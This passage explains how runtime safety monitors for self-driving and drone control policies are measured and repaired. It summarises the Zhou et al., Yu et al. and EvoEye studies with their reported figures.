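Measuring coverage takes more simulated driving as the policy improves. Measuring a coverage of 75% to within 5 percentage points takes about 290 situations in which the policy would have crashed. That requires about 580 km of simulated driving with C2 in default traffic, and 2.9 million km with a policy that crashes once in 10,000 km. Adaptive splitting could reduce this distance, but engineers would have to correct for its selection of dangerous runs.

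### Repairing the policy

Logged alarms can also serve as training data. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) pair a learned policy with a safety controller that takes over if the policy's next action would leave no safe continuation. The simplest repair trains the policy to copy the resulting drives, including the interventions. But an intervention may be safe and still perform badly. Zhou and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting loss in performance, and this bound grows with the square of the drive's length when interventions are frequent. They therefore prefer to look for safe trajectories as close as possible to what the original policy would have done.

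The test case was a reinforcement-learning policy that drives an underpowered car up a hill and must not exceed a speed limit at the top. The original policy averaged 83.8 steps but broke the limit. It averaged 89.3 steps after the simple repair and 84.9 after the preferred one. After the preferred repair, the policy kept to the limit in every run and the safety controller no longer intervened.

If the monitor detects no violations here, that is good evidence that the policy obeys the rule, because the forbidden speeds are known exactly. In traffic, the policy may instead have shifted to violations that the monitor cannot detect. Telling these cases apart requires a measure that was not used in the repair.

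*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) provides such a measure. Its monitor checks a learned policy together with a learned barrier certificate, and raises an alarm if the policy breaks the safety rule or a condition of the certificate fails. The flagged states become training data for both networks. In a simulation, a delivery drone had to avoid 1,024 others, and the success measure was the share of time it spent outside the unsafe region, regardless of what the certificate indicated.

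| Training data for the repair | New states | Time outside the unsafe region |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | – | 93.99% |
| States that broke the safety rule | 878 | 96.61% |
| States that broke the rule or the certificate | 548 | 99.13% |
| States flagged by a predictive version of the monitor | 146 | 99.06% |

The certificate-based alarms led to a better policy from fewer examples, perhaps because they include states from which the drone could still avoid the danger. Yu and colleagues give no guarantee that a repaired policy is correct and recommend the method only for policies that already work well. The drone's policy was trained jointly with its certificate, not from a reward, so the figures don't apply to a reinforcement-learning driver.

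### Repairing the monitor

The alternative is to retrain the monitor on its own mistakes. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) does this for a network that predicts whether Apollo will crash within three seconds. The network takes as input the messages from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules over the last five time steps, a quarter of a second.

After each simulated drive, the program compares the predicted probability of a crash, $\hat y_i$, with what happened, $y_i$ (1 if a crash followed within three seconds, otherwise 0). The average error over the drive's $n$ time steps is

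$$f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\hat y_i-y_i|.$$

The program then creates new scenarios. It mostly varies drives in areas where the errors are large or differ widely between similar scenarios, and otherwise samples at random. After every 20 new drives, it retrains the monitor and recalculates all the errors. A search that only looked for crashes would keep finding ones the monitor already predicts. With the same six hours of simulation, EvoEye's search beat both random sampling and a crash-oriented search by up to 13.2 points of F1 on dangerous situations that the monitor had previously missed.

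The monitor that EvoEye starts from still raises many false alarms. At the more sensitive of two settings, it caught all 25 crashes in the motorway test, but only 37.3% of the drives with an alarm ended in a crash. That implies it also raised alarms in about 42 of the 50 crash-free drives. The median warning time was 4.2 seconds, longer than the three-second horizon, so many of the first alarms came at moments labelled safe in the evaluation.

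Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on collisions, not traffic rules, and on software that stayed the same throughout. The search could work for a reinforcement-learning policy if drives were labeled by whether they broke a formal traffic rule instead of whether they ended in a crash. But if the policy turns observations directly into commands, there are no messages between modules to use as input to the monitor. Each policy update would also require a new search, because the update may change which of the monitor's blind spots matter. If engineers also retrain the policy on the repaired monitor's alarms, they need a set of test drives that they haven't used for either the policy or the monitor.
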